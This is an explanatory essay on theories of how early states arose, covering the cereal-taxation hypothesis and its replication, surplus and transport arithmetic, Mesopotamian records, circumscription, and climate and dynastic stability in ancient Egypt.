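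Societies that lived mainly on cereals were on average 0.71 of a step higher in hierarchy than the rest. Cereals may not have caused the difference, because rulers may have made people plant grain, as Scott believed. The researchers therefore used estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of how many calories each crop could yield in a given place with only rainfall and simple farming methods. Rulers cannot change the climate, so hierarchy could not have caused a natural advantage for cereals.

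The researchers estimated the effect of cereals using only the part of crop choice that this natural advantage predicts. Living on cereals raised hierarchy by 1.17 steps, roughly the difference between a large chiefdom and a state. When they also accounted for continent and the land's overall productivity, the estimate was 1.06 steps, and productivity itself made almost no difference.

They found some evidence for taxation too. On a scale from 0 (no tribute or tax) to 2 (regular or burdensome taxation), growing cereals raised the score by about 1, and productive land had no clear effect. The comparison covers only 56 societies, and the researchers advise caution.

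Their method assumes that a climate favouring cereals affects hierarchy only through the choice of crop. That is doubtful, because the tropics differ from temperate regions in disease and much else. When the researchers controlled for rainfall, temperature, altitude, isolation and other factors together, the effect fell to 0.80 steps.

The two theories are also hard to separate with these data because cereals tend to have a larger advantage where land is more productive. The correlation between the two measures is nearly 0.8. The FAO figures also describe modern crops and leave out the labour each crop needs. An error in either measure could make one theory look better than the other.

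### What a replication found

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) checked this part of the work for the Institute for Replication, which organises re-examinations of published research. They got almost identical results with the original data and code, then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data. The table gives the estimated effect of cereals, in steps of hierarchy, after accounting for land productivity. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if cereals had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

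| Version of the analysis | Effect of cereals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.06 | 0.056 |
| Without allowing for continents | 0.86 | 0.215 |
| Capping the largest 3% of cereal advantages | 0.63 | 0.147 |
| Allowing for broad climate zones | 0.42 | 0.580 |
| Only societies living on cereals or tubers | 1.26 | 0.098 |
| Adding land that suits only tubers | 1.18 | 0.034 |

The effect is positive in every row, but only one p-value is below 0.05. The climate row matters most, because the original method relies on climate to predict which crop people grew. In another version, which kept the climate zones and let a statistical procedure choose the other factors, cereals had about zero effect and land productivity had a small positive one.

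Cook and colleagues also questioned the claim that farming without cereals makes no difference to hierarchy. The original comparison group included people who did not farm at all. Among farming societies, those that got more of their food from farming had more hierarchy, whichever crop they grew.

Their results leave the theory plausible but show that the atlas is too weak to settle the question. One of their checks is less persuasive. They used the cereal advantage to predict land productivity and found that productivity then appeared to raise hierarchy, but the two measures are so closely correlated that either can easily act as a proxy for the other. The replication also covered only the atlas, not the original paper's several other tests.

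### States in AD 450 and the crop exchange after 1492

One of these other tests uses scores for the territories of 159 modern countries at fifty-year intervals. A territory scores 1 if it had a government above the tribal level, 0.75 if it had a chiefdom and 0 if it had no authority above the tribe. To estimate which crops early farmers could have domesticated, the researchers mapped the closest wild relatives of modern crops.

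In AD 450, territories with wild relatives of cereals but not of roots and tubers scored about 0.5 higher than territories with neither, a large difference given that the average score was 0.38. Territories with wild relatives of both scored no higher than those with neither. This fits the theory well, because farmers with a choice could grow the crop that was harder to tax. But the comparison covers 151 territories at one date, and places with wild relatives of cereals alone, such as the Fertile Crescent, may have had other advantages.

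The researchers accounted for such lasting differences between places by studying what happened when crops crossed the Atlantic. Before 1500, maize was the only major cereal in the Americas, which also had cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes. The Old World had the other cereals but only one of the main root crops, the yam. The exchange changed the advantage of cereals by different amounts in different places, so the researchers could compare each territory with its own past.

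From 1000 to 1950, a one-standard-deviation rise in the cereal advantage raised a territory's score by 0.19, or by 0.27 after controlling for land productivity, which had no clear effect of its own. Before 1500, the territories that later gained most from the exchange were not moving towards hierarchy faster than the others.

However, most of the effect appears in the 16th century, while the researchers note that people in Europe and Africa took up American crops only in the 17th. European conquest of the Americas was also under way in the 16th century. When the researchers left out the periods in which territories were colonies or protectorates, the effect shrank by about a third but remained. It also remained when they left out 1500 to 1750, which suggests that the long-run result does not depend on those years. The exchange is still their best evidence that something more than fixed geography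 connects cereals with states, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the new crops.

### Ancient cities and dated sites

States had existed for thousands of years by AD 450, so the researchers also looked for earlier signs of hierarchy. They divided the world's land into squares of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. Among squares with wild relatives of cereals only, 21 per cent had a city founded before AD 400, compared with 1.3 per cent of the rest. Comparing squares within the same modern country roughly halved the gap.

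The evidence is weaker for earlier dates. Squares with only wild cereals were about 0.9 of a percentage point more likely to have a large settlement by 500 BCE. Controlling for a full set of other factors reduced the gap to about 0.4 of a point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The study also compares the same places before and after farming arrived, using a 1975 archaeological atlas with 4,215 radiocarbon-dated sites. Of these, 825 were older than the start of farming in their area and 3,309 were younger. After farming arrived, the chance of finding a site rose by about 14 percentage points more in areas with only wild cereals than in areas with no wild relatives of crops. In areas with wild roots and tubers, it rose no more than in areas with no wild relatives.

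This test shows that cereal farmers left more behind for archaeologists to find, perhaps partly because granaries and mud-brick houses in dry country survive better than wooden buildings in a rainforest. The result is consistent with the appropriability theory, but the presence of a site is weak evidence of a government or of who could tax whom.

### Which came first

The tests so far mostly show whether cereals and hierarchy occur together. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) tested which came first. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and used a statistical model to estimate when each feature appeared or disappeared along its branches. For example, if a group of related peoples all grow grain but only one branch has states, their common ancestors probably grew grain before any of these peoples had a state.

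Opie and Atkinson found that grain growing most likely came before states, and that it predicted the later appearance of taxes. Intensive farming, with irrigation or fertiliser, was as likely to be a result of states as a cause. That is evidence against Childe's version of the surplus theory, in which irrigation came first. In a popular account of the work, *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, they add that societies tended to lose vegetables, fruit, roots and tubers as states formed. They take this as a sign that states favoured the crops they could tax.

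Writing was more likely to appear in societies that already raised taxes, and societies with states did not later lose it. Opie and Atkinson think that people adopted it to record taxes. This would fit the order of events in Mesopotamia, where, by Heldring's dates, the first state existed for about eight centuries before writing appeared. Writing may then have helped rulers run and extend the tax system they already had. Evidence on this is still scarce, and *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) describes the effects of writing as surprisingly poorly understood.

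Opie and Atkinson warn that their model's assumptions limit any conclusion about causes, and that small samples make some results less reliable. A family tree of languages is also best at tracing what people inherit from their ancestors, but a conqueror can bring grain, taxes and writing to a people all at once, and the people may keep their own language. Their study is still useful because it also connects grain with states, using a very different method from that of Mayshar and colleagues.

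Grain alone was clearly not enough to produce a state, since the first state in Mesopotamia appeared long after the first crops. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022), which draws on Scott, suggests that most of humanity did not live under a centralised government until about the 17th century.

### Other routes from grain to rulers

Even if cereals did lead to hierarchy, taxation may not have been the reason. Mayshar and colleagues admit that their statistics do not identify the mechanism and that several other explanations fit the same results.

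Storage itself may have needed leaders. Archaeologists found a communal storage pit in the Jordan Valley from about 9000 BCE, before people there had fully domesticated cereals. One large pit protects grain from damp and mice more efficiently than many small ones, but someone has to look after it and share out the grain. A leader's power may have begun with this service to the village. A central store could also have insured people against bad harvests. The researchers doubt that this needed a government, because relatives could help one another, and they note that families in the dense Neolithic village of Çatalhöyük, in what is now Turkey, stored grain in their own homes.

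Grain may also have attracted raiders, so that villagers wanted protection whether or not anyone taxed them. It is easy to transport, so it may have encouraged trade, and traders need roads, markets and someone to settle disputes. Irrigation may have required officials to organise it, although critics point out that local communities built irrigation works before strong central states existed. When the researchers accounted for irrigation and distance from rivers and coasts, the effect of cereals barely changed. Trade and irrigation are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but this result can't separate taxation from protection, since both depend on a store that outsiders can take.

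Political change may also have come before the new crop. The Bushong of the Congo interior were a tribal society until the 17th century, when one of their leaders encouraged them to grow maize, a crop new to Africa, and founded a kingdom. The Lele, who lived across the river in the same environment, avoided cereals and had no such ruler. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson take this as evidence that political change led to better farming, while Mayshar and colleagues take it as evidence that the crop was important. Both could be right, because an ambitious leader may need a taxable crop and also get people to plant it.

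The division into cereals and everything else is also crude. It leaves out beans, fruit and fish, and it classes all roots as hard to take, although the Incas could store potatoes by freeze-drying them. Livestock is easy to take but expensive to keep. Venice and the Nabataeans, a people of the ancient Near East, built states mainly by taxing trade, so the theory applies at most to states that relied on farming.

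### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) studies something close to a ruler deciding what to tax, which archaeologists cannot observe. It examines the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas to armed groups and to soldiers acting on their own account. Two minerals mined there differ much as grain and cassava do. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. Porters carry it out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, and planes take it to the world market. A gold miner typically produces between a tenth of a gram and ten grams a day, and can hide the gold or even swallow it.

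Sánchez de la Sierra's team visited 239 villages and their 411 mining sites and reconstructed the events of each year from 1995 to 2013, using private interviews and week-long work with local elders and miners. He then looked at two price jumps that the armed groups had not caused. In 2000, demand for coltan surged after Sony announced the PlayStation 2, and the price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe investment.

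When coltan became valuable, armed groups attacked the mines, and those that won stayed, taxing the ore as it left and protecting the miners. The economist Mancur Olson called them "stationary bandits", because a bandit who stays in one place gains from letting others produce. This happened mainly at mines near airports, where the ore could be flown out. So far this is what the appropriability theory predicts.

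Armed groups could not tax gold they could not find, so they settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the income from mining, on average a ten-hour walk from the mine. They sold permits to work in the mines, charged each person a poll tax and taxed sellers in the food market. These taxes are harder to collect, so the groups set up tax offices and courts to support them. When the coltan price rose, by contrast, armed groups dismantled such offices in coltan villages, because taxing bags of ore was easier.

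Sánchez de la Sierra compares this with early modern Europe. England could tax valuable foreign trade at its ports with a simple customs system, while the French crown had to tax people and transactions in the interior and built a larger organisation to do it.

Because gold was hard to take, rulers in the gold villages taxed the people who had earned money from it, and built something more like a state. This is a problem for any simple version of the theory that such products keep rulers away. Roots and tubers may have protected farmers partly because early villagers had little else to tax, but gold miners had to sell their gold and spend the proceeds in a known place, where an armed group could wait for them.

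The study has some advantages over the historical tests. It compares each place with itself over time, and Congo produces too little gold (0.08 per cent of the world total) to influence the price. Congo's share of coltan was larger, but the price surge in 2000 came from speculation in the industry. The study's main weakness is that its data depend on people's memories of events up to about 20 years earlier, although the surveyors cross-checked accounts from several people.

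The armed groups could also copy earlier governments. One of them, the NDC-R, taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages in 2017, took censuses and issued tax tokens modelled on those of the Belgian colonial state. The study is good evidence of how people with weapons respond to what they can tax, but weaker evidence of how the first rulers arose among people who had never been taxed.

Households owned more and were better off overall where the group belonged to a local militia or the Congolese army, but not where it came from outside. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that when a military operation prevented rebels from collecting taxes, the rebels began to plunder the villagers they had been taxing.

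## How food surplus supported specialists, officials and soldiers

According to the surplus theory, stored food freed some people from farming, and a few of them became rulers. The number of people it could free depended on how much each farm household grew beyond its own needs and how far the food had to travel.

### How many people a harvest can free

Suppose every household needs the same amount of food and a farm household grows q times that amount. If a share s of all households does not farm, the other 1 − s must feed everyone, so (1 − s) × q has to be at least 1. The largest possible share of non-farmers is therefore

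s = 1 − 1/q

If each farm household grows a tenth more than it needs, q is 1.1 and s is about 9 per cent, so about 909 of every 1,000 households must farm and 91 can do something else. In the village that paid a fifth of its harvest to a collector, 64 farmers grew 80 units of food, so q was 1.25 and a fifth of the people living on the harvest did not have to farm.

The formula gives a maximum, which a society reaches only if farmers grow a surplus every year and hand over all of it. A harvest one-tenth smaller than usual would leave a household with a q of 1.1 slightly short of its own needs. The non-farmers would then go hungry unless someone had stored grain from an earlier year.

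A village of 60 households with a q of 1.1 could feed about five households that did not farm, enough for a potter and a priest. At the same q, feeding the households of 100 soldiers would take the surplus of 1,000 farm households. If Childe's Neolithic villages of 200 to 400 people had five people to a household, someone would have to collect that surplus from 12 to 25 villages. A village could therefore have had full-time craftspeople without any authority above it, but a full-time army needed an authority that could collect food from many villages.

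### What transport takes

People and animals that carry food also eat it. Suppose a donkey carries 80 kilograms of grain and walks 25 kilometres a day, and it and its driver together eat 4 kilograms a day, including on the way home. A delivery to a town five days away uses up 40 kilograms, half the load, and a town ten days away gets nothing. These are round figures for illustration, and a donkey that finds good grazing can go further, but every pack animal has a limit of this kind.

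If only a fraction f of the surplus arrives, each farm household supports f × (q − 1) other households. The table shows the effect of losing half the surplus in transit (f = 0.5).

| Food grown, as a multiple of need (q) | Most non-farmers, nothing lost | Most non-farmers, half lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 5% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |

Boat crews ate very little of the grain they carried. A boat with five tonnes of grain and a crew of four, each eating a kilogram a day, would use less than 2 per cent of its cargo on a journey of ten days each way. Southern Mesopotamia had rivers and canals, so its cities could draw on a much larger area than an inland town that relied on donkeys.

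The Aztecs had no donkeys or horses. Their capital, Tenochtitlan, had between 150,000 and 300,000 people and stood in a lake, so canoes could bring in food. But their empire covered less than 30,000 square kilometres. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) attribute this mainly to having to move troops and supplies on foot. They think it is probably no coincidence that the Incas, who had llamas to carry loads, built the only very large empire in the Americas. Two empires are weak evidence, but the difference is what we would expect if transport limited an empire's size.

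### Bowls, tablets and workshops in Mesopotamia

Excavators have found enormous numbers of crude clay bowls with sloping rims at Mesopotamian sites of the fourth millennium BCE. Potters made them by pressing clay into moulds, and people often threw them away unbroken. The archaeologist Hans Nissen argued that the bowls held workers' daily barley rations. In the earliest writing, the sign for eating or issuing food combines a human head with what looks like one of these bowls.

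If Nissen was right that the bowls held rations, some institution in Uruk was feeding large numbers of its workers. But the bowls vary in size more than one would expect of a standard ration, and other archaeologists think people baked bread in them or used them for offerings or shared meals. We know that potters made these cheap bowls in bulk, but their use for rations is an inference.

The clay tablets are better evidence. Scribes began writing on them around 3300 or 3200 BCE, and Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, assembled 6,573 that date from before 2700 BCE. They report that specialists agree nearly all of these record economic transactions. Scribes also copied out lists of words, including one of titles and professions that seems to run from the highest rank to the lowest. Uruk therefore had named offices by the late fourth millennium, though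 a title does not prove that its holder did nothing else. Scholars also cannot always tell whether an entry for barley refers to a ration, a tax or seed for the next year.

Much fuller accounts survive from about 2400 BCE at Girsu, in the city-state of Lagash. They come from a large estate run by the ruler's wife, which a later ruler assigned to the goddess Bau. Its scribes recorded monthly issues of barley to hundreds of people, including brewers, herders, and women who spun and wove wool. Other men held plots of the estate's land and received barley for only part of the year. They dug canals and fought when the ruler needed them.

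By about 2050 BCE, a typical monthly ration was 60 litres of barley for a man and 30 for a woman, and the largest weaving workshops employed thousands of women and children. Many of the women were poor or had come as captives. Although these workers were specialists, stored grain gave them little freedom, because it allowed institutions to keep them at work for little more than their food.

Early twentieth-century scholars inferred from the Girsu archive that temples owned all the land and fed the whole city. Later scholars found records of families selling their own land and concluded that the big estates were only part of the economy. The archive covers only the people on one estate's books, so it does not show what share of the population lived on rations.

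### The first permanent troops

Around 2500 BCE, artists in Ur and Lagash depicted ranks of men with matching helmets and spears. These men had been equipped and trained to fight together, but the pictures don't show what they did for the rest of the year. The men who held plots of land at Girsu show that a city could raise an army from people who spent most of their time on other work.

The earliest strong evidence for permanent troops dates from about 2300 BCE. Sargon, who founded the Akkadian dynasty, boasted in an inscription known from later copies that 5,400 men ate bread before him every day. Historians often call these men the first standing army. Sargon may have exaggerated the number, and he did not say that all the men were soldiers, so some may have been officials or craftsmen.

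The later ration figures suggest how much barley such a force would need. If a farming couple and their three children ate 150 litres a month and grew a tenth more than that, they could spare 15 litres. Four such families could feed one man on 60 litres a month, so feeding Sargon's 5,400 men would take 21,600 families. If each family grew 50% more than it needed, 4,320 would be enough. Either way, no single village or small town could have fed the force, and Sargon could expect to keep the men only while the food kept coming. AI might loosen that constraint for a modern ruler.

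Permanent military forces were uncommon among the earliest states. Heldring searched Seshat, a databank of past societies, for the places that scholars usually list as the first states. Most had a professional priesthood and some writing, but most had no recorded full-time officials or professional military officers. This is weak evidence that such officers did not exist, since they are hard to identify without written records, and Heldring notes that Seshat's entries do not always match the archaeological reviews he cites.

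### Living off farmers or solving their problems

Surplus food allowed rulers to support soldiers and officials, but it doesn't explain why farmers obeyed them. According to *extractive* theories, a powerful minority created the state to live off everyone else. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, described the state as an organisation that the exploiting class uses to hold down the exploited. In Mancur Olson's version, the minority are stationary bandits, like the armed groups in eastern Congo.

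*Cooperative* theories hold that people accept a government because it solves problems they cannot solve separately. For the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes the main problem was violence, for John Locke it was settling disputes, and for the historian Karl Wittfogel it was irrigation. Both kinds of theory allow for taxes and useful services, but in an extractive theory the services come later, when rulers have to bargain with the people they tax.

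Allen and colleagues tried to tell the theories apart in southern Iraq, where there is too little rain to farm without irrigation. In about 2850 BCE the river broke through its natural banks and changed course, probably within weeks. This left some farmers 30 to 40 kilometres from water, while others kept their access. The stranded farmers needed long canals, which several communities would have to dig together, and they had little left to steal. States should have appeared where the river still ran if they form to extract, or where it had gone if they form to solve shared problems.

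The researchers divided the plain into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres wide, and followed them through five periods from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared the change in squares that lost the river with the change in squares whose access to water stayed the same. Before the river moved, the two groups were developing in similar ways.

| What the researchers measured | Extra change where the river left, in percentage points | Average over all periods |
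|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | 14 | 6% |
| Canal within five kilometres | 12 | 28% |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | 11 | 14% |
| Tablets from the nearest city, as a sign of tribute | 21 | 19% |

Almost all of the first effect came from new states, such as those centred on Umma, Nippur and Adab, rather than from old ones expanding. The effect was 18 points in densely settled areas and only 3 in thinly settled ones. It was 22 points where villages lay along the slope of the plain, so that one canal could serve several of them, and about zero where each village would have needed its own. Allen and colleagues think this explains why states were rare. Most people who lost their water could move or take up herding, and a government was worth having only where cooperation brought unusually large benefits.

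The researchers also searched the texts of 5,885 tablets. The title *lugal*, which later came to mean king, appears only after the river moved, and mentions of lesser chiefs increased by about 40 per cent. The researchers conclude that extended families, which already settled their own disputes, formed governments by applying the same arrangement to several families. The *lugal* had no direct power over individuals and relied on the heads of families to get canals dug and tribute delivered.

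This is the most direct test of the two theories so far, but it has several weaknesses. It measures tribute only by whether archaeologists have found a tablet in the nearest city, so the measure could equally reflect the spread of writing. Explicit mentions of tribute are rare even after the river moved. The results also depend on one event and about a dozen important cities. The analysis covers hundreds of squares, but many share the same nearest city and so do not provide separate evidence.

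The prediction from extractive theories is also open to question, because an extractive ruler might have done well in the same places. Stranded land was a poor target for a few years, but a new canal made it productive again. Anyone who controlled where water entered the canal could threaten to cut off every farm along it, which is harder to do on a river bank.

Even if the interpretation is right, it applies only to the second wave of Mesopotamian states. Uruk had large public buildings by about 3900 BCE, a thousand years before the river moved, so the river's move cannot explain how government began there.

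A cooperative beginning also doesn't guarantee a cooperative government. Allen and colleagues point out that a government needs some power of enforcement to get canals built and can later use that power against its own people. Historians see assemblies disappear and slavery become more important from about 2000 BCE. Yet the researchers found that canals still tended to appear where the water had left after five later river shifts, the last around 450 CE. This result fits both theories, because even empires had reason to irrigate land they couldn't tax when it was dry.

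### Farming and weapons together

Turchin and colleagues compared many more explanations, using Seshat's records of 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They measured each society's size, its number of ranks, and how many of 11 features of specialised government it had, including professional soldiers and priests, full-time officials and judges. They then tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes to find which conditions in one century predicted these measures in the next.

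Only farming and warfare had consistent effects. The strongest predictor was the arrival of iron and cavalry, followed by other advances in weapons and armour, the yield of the land, and the time since farming had become common. Irrigation, public works, markets, class divisions and reliance on grain added little or nothing.

Reverse causation, in which large states invented better weapons, seems unlikely. Herders without a state invented mounted warfare on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas, and it spread from there. According to *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier study that also used Seshat, the size of a state and the sophistication of its government played no major role in the spread of military technology.

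The model for size gives an idea of how much each cause mattered. If S is the size of a society on a scale where 5 means about 100,000 people and 6 means about a million, then

next century's S = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16W

A is the yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming became common, and W is 0 before iron and cavalry and 2 once both have arrived. Societies grow or shrink until S stops changing. With L fixed at 2,000 years, the equation gives these resting points:

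| Yield | Iron and cavalry | S settles at | Approximate population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne per hectare | No | 4.4 | 27,000 |
| 2 tonnes per hectare | No | 5.0 | 100,000 |
| 1 tonne per hectare | Yes | 5.9 | 850,000 |

The published coefficients are rounded, so the populations are very rough. But in this model iron and cavalry have a much larger effect than doubling yields.

These results partly support the productivity theory. Better farming came before larger and more hierarchical societies, even after the researchers allowed for warfare. They conclude that better farming was necessary but not sufficient for such societies to develop. Among 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, 23 per cent had no state of at least 100,000 square kilometres before 1500 CE. Where such states did form, they most often appeared about two thousand years after the adoption of farming.

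However, the measure of productivity is food per hectare, not per farmer. Higher yields can support a denser population without leaving each household more to spare, as in the village whose population quadrupled after its tools improved. A ruler could still gain by taxing four times as many people. The results therefore support the idea that farming provided the people and tax base for large states, but they offer little evidence on whether farmers had a growing surplus of their own.

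The study is also mainly about how states grew. Iron and cavalry spread from around 1000 BCE, about three thousand years after the first state at Uruk, so they cannot explain how states began. The focus on growth also makes the result for grain less damaging to the appropriability theory. If nearly all early states already depended on a crop that was easy to tax, grain cannot explain why some later grew larger than others.

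The weak result for public works counts less against cooperative theories than it seems to, because the databank records whether a society had canals or roads, while the theories are about whether people needed them. If a government and its canals appeared in the same century, as the Iraqi evidence suggests, the presence of canals would not help predict the government.

### Which came first

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that farming, cities, hierarchy and inequality usually rose together over long periods, so it is hard to establish the order in which they arose. Borcan, Olsson and Putterman (2021) tried to do so for the territories of 159 modern countries in *Transition to agriculture and first state presence*. On average, the first full state appeared about 3,400 years after people came to rely on farming in places where states arose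 without outside models, and about 2,700 years after in places where outsiders imposed the first state.

They also examined societies of 2000 and 1000 BCE and found that those with three or more social classes were much more likely to have an authority above the tribe. They argue that farming led first to social classes and then to a governing elite. But classes and central authority appear together in these data, so the order is their interpretation, and rulers could instead have created the classes.

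Irrigation and other intensive farming should have raised the surplus, but Opie and Atkinson found that intensive farming was as likely to result from states as to cause them. In their model, societies with intensive farming acquired a state at twice the rate of those without it, and societies with a state took up intensive farming at about six times the rate of those without one.

The order of development in and around Mesopotamia differed between occupations. Susiana, in south-western Iran, had communal granaries before there was a state, so someone was probably already looking after a shared store. Uruk had public buildings some six centuries before its scribes wrote down the titles of officials, but the officials may be as old as the buildings, because titles could not be recorded before writing. Specialised government and hierarchy probably developed together, which fits the results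 from Seshat. After Turchin and colleagues allowed for farming and warfare, the number of ranks in one century did not help predict how specialised government would be in the next.

Permanent soldiers came last, after specialists and officials. Sargon fed his 5,400 men some 1,600 years after Uruk's first large public buildings, and even the pictures of men in matching helmets are more than a thousand years later than those buildings. This timing counts against the version of the extractive theory in which full-time fighters first subdued the farmers, although it does not rule out force. Seals carved in late fourth-millennium Uruk show bound captives in front of a man with a spear, who could have taken them with farmers who fought for a few weeks and went home for the harvest.

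## Exit, resistance and societies that do not fit the sequence

Farmers had some protection against rulers if they could grow a crop that tax collectors could not reach. Being able to move away also protected them, because a ruler could take no more than they would lose by leaving. If a family can grow 100 units of food in the ruler's valley and 40 in untaxed hills beyond it, the ruler can take at most 60. If wetter weather raises the yield in the hills to 70, the most the ruler can take falls to 30.

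Carneiro (1970) attributed the rise of states to the lack of such an escape in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*. He called this *circumscription*, meaning that the land outside a ruler's territory is so poor that leaving is unattractive.

### War in places with no way out

Carneiro denied that farming automatically creates a surplus. Nearly all the peoples of the Amazon farmed without producing one, yet several tribes grew far more manioc than they needed once European settlers wanted to buy it, so they had been able to grow more all along. He argued that war made farmers elsewhere produce a surplus.

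Even in the more crowded parts of the Amazon, villages stood at least 10 or 15 miles apart, with more forest around them than they could use. Villagers fought for revenge or prestige, or to capture women. The losers could move to another stretch of forest and farm about as well as before, so war scattered people.

On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in short, narrow valleys enclosed by mountains, sea and desert. Villages multiplied until they had filled the good land. People then built terraces and irrigation works, but the demand for land grew faster than the supply, and villages went to war over fields. Here the losers had nowhere to go. If the victors let them stay, they had to pay tribute, which meant growing more food than before. Defeat forced them to produce a surplus, much as the collector did in the village model.

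The winners became chiefdoms, which fought one another until the strongest ruled a whole valley. Successful warriors administered the conquered land and formed an upper class with the ruler's relatives, while captives became servants and slaves. People who had lost their fields moved to the towns and worked as craftsmen for a share of the tribute. In this account specialists appear after conquerors, reversing two links of the surplus theory. Carneiro acknowledged that he had inferred the events in Peru but thought they fitted the archaeology.

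### Did conquest come first?

In *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016) tested the claim about war on 166 societies that ethnographers and historians described. For each society, they recorded the aims of warfare and the number of levels of authority above the local community.

| Levels above the community | Societies | Fought to subjugate people or territory | Fought for land to use | Fought for plunder |
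|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| 1 | 43 | 12% | 44% | 72% |
| 2 | 22 | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 18 | 61% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 11 | 82% | 27% | 27% |

Independent villages fought often, but almost never to rule over the people they beat. Zinkina and colleagues conclude that wars of conquest look more like a result of chiefdoms and states than their cause.

The top row is weaker evidence than it seems, because a village that conquered and ruled its neighbours would have a level of authority above the community and so would no longer be in that row. The second row is stronger evidence, because if conquest had created most simple chiefdoms, one would expect more than 12 per cent of them to fight for conquest.

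The New Guinea highlands are another difficulty. People there farmed for five or six thousand years, hemmed in by mountains and neighboring groups, and fought constantly, but no chiefdoms emerged. Their staples were roots and tubers, so a victor would have had little to collect. Perhaps rulers needed both a population that could not leave and a crop they could take.

In *The Circumscription Theory* (2012), Carneiro revised his original argument. Because the Olmec and the Maya had built complex societies in fairly open country, he now held that circumscription speeds up state formation but isn't essential to it. He also doubted that most chiefdoms had begun with one village conquering the rest. He thought allied villages more often appointed a war leader, and when wars became frequent, the leader's loyal fighters helped him keep his powers in peacetime. He found examples in sixteenth-century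 Venezuela and Guyana. Zinkina and colleagues think this version is plausible, but point out that it works just as well without circumscription.

Testart (2012), in *Comment on R. L. Carneiro's Article on the Origin of the State*, took the concession to show that the environment was only a catalyst. He believed that states began when one man had enough dependent followers, often slaves, to forbid everyone else to pursue feuds. He also argued that archaeologists miss many states. Rwanda and Burundi had kings but no towns, writing or monuments, and we know they were states only from history and ethnography. If similar kingdoms existed in open country five thousand years ago, the link between early states and enclosed valleys would look stronger than it really was. The same problem could affect every test that identifies early states by their remains.

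*Early State Formation* (Stocker and Xiao, 2019) rejects the theory completely because people have always crossed mountains and deserts on foot. People could leave the Valley of Mexico, but the theory requires only that farmers who left would be worse off.

### Measuring how hard it was to leave

The economist David Schönholzer and Pieter François measured circumscription by dividing land into squares and subtracting the average farm productivity of the surrounding squares from that of each square. A square that yields 8 scores 5 if its neighbours average 3, and 0 if they also average 8. The Nile valley scores high and the American Midwest scores low.

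Heldring reports that states appeared earlier in high-scoring places, whether the two researchers compared individual societies, archaeological sites or cells in a grid of the whole world. According to *The Origins of States*, an essay about their work, 76 per cent of societies without a state in circumscribed places had public goods such as irrigation, roads or food stores, compared with 20 per cent of those elsewhere. Trade and organised warfare were also more common in circumscribed places. These developments followed soon after farming on the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, but took about 3,000 years longer in the middle Ganges valley, where people could easily move on.

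About a fifth of the societies without a state had inherited rank, and the share did not vary systematically with how hard it was to leave. If circumscription worked only by letting the strong dominate the weak, inherited rank should have been more common where leaving was harder. People who could not leave may have had more reason to dig a canal together, as well as less chance of avoiding a tax. However, inherited rank is much harder to detect archaeologically than a canal.

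The essay also suggests that the link between cereals and states may be spurious, because circumscribed societies were the ones that built food stores. That does not follow, because tax collectors need stored food.

Mayoral and Olsson (2026), in *Pharaoh's Cage*, a working paper first issued in 2019, studied ancient Egypt, where the difficulty of leaving the state changed over time. Summer rain in the Ethiopian highlands fed the Nile floods, and winter rain from the Mediterranean made Sinai and the land around it green enough for herding and hunting. The two weather systems varied almost independently. Mayoral and Olsson compared records of both, preserved in stalagmites from a cave in Oman and another near Jerusalem, with lists of Egyptian rulers and dynasties from 2685 to 750 BCE.

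Egypt was most stable when the floods were moderate, because low floods left fields dry and high ones damaged the irrigation works. Instability also increased about ten years after wet periods in the hinterland. Mayoral and Olsson argue that the rain gave farmers somewhere else to live, so the state lost taxpayers or had to demand less of them.

The size of the delay is uncertain. The measurements from the cave near Jerusalem are about 28 years apart on average, so the researchers had to estimate the values in between. They also treat every change of ruler as a sign of instability, even when a king died naturally. A greener Sinai could also have supported more herders, who might have raided Egypt or settled there, so a dynasty could have fallen without any farmers leaving.

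It is also unclear whether wet conditions in the hinterland strengthened or weakened the state. The working paper's abstract reports an immediate rise in pyramid building and military activity when the hinterland was wet. *Political instability, state capacity and climate change in ancient times*, a Barcelona School of Economics summary of the same research, reports that wet conditions lowered state capacity. For compute, the corresponding question is how much customers and developers would lose by switching suppliers.

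### Rank without farming

On the north-west coast of North America, peoples such as the Tlingit and the Haida lived mainly on fish. Salmon swam up the rivers in huge numbers for a short season, and families dried or smoked enough to last the winter. These peoples inherited noble or common rank and kept slaves, whose children were also slaves.

Testart argued in a 1982 article on food storage among hunter-gatherers that the important division is between people who store food and people who do not, whether or not they farm. Where food is plentiful but seasonal, people who can preserve it settle beside their stores, grow in number and begin to accumulate wealth unequally. Salmon is much like grain in this respect, since it comes in all at once and, when dried, keeps for months.

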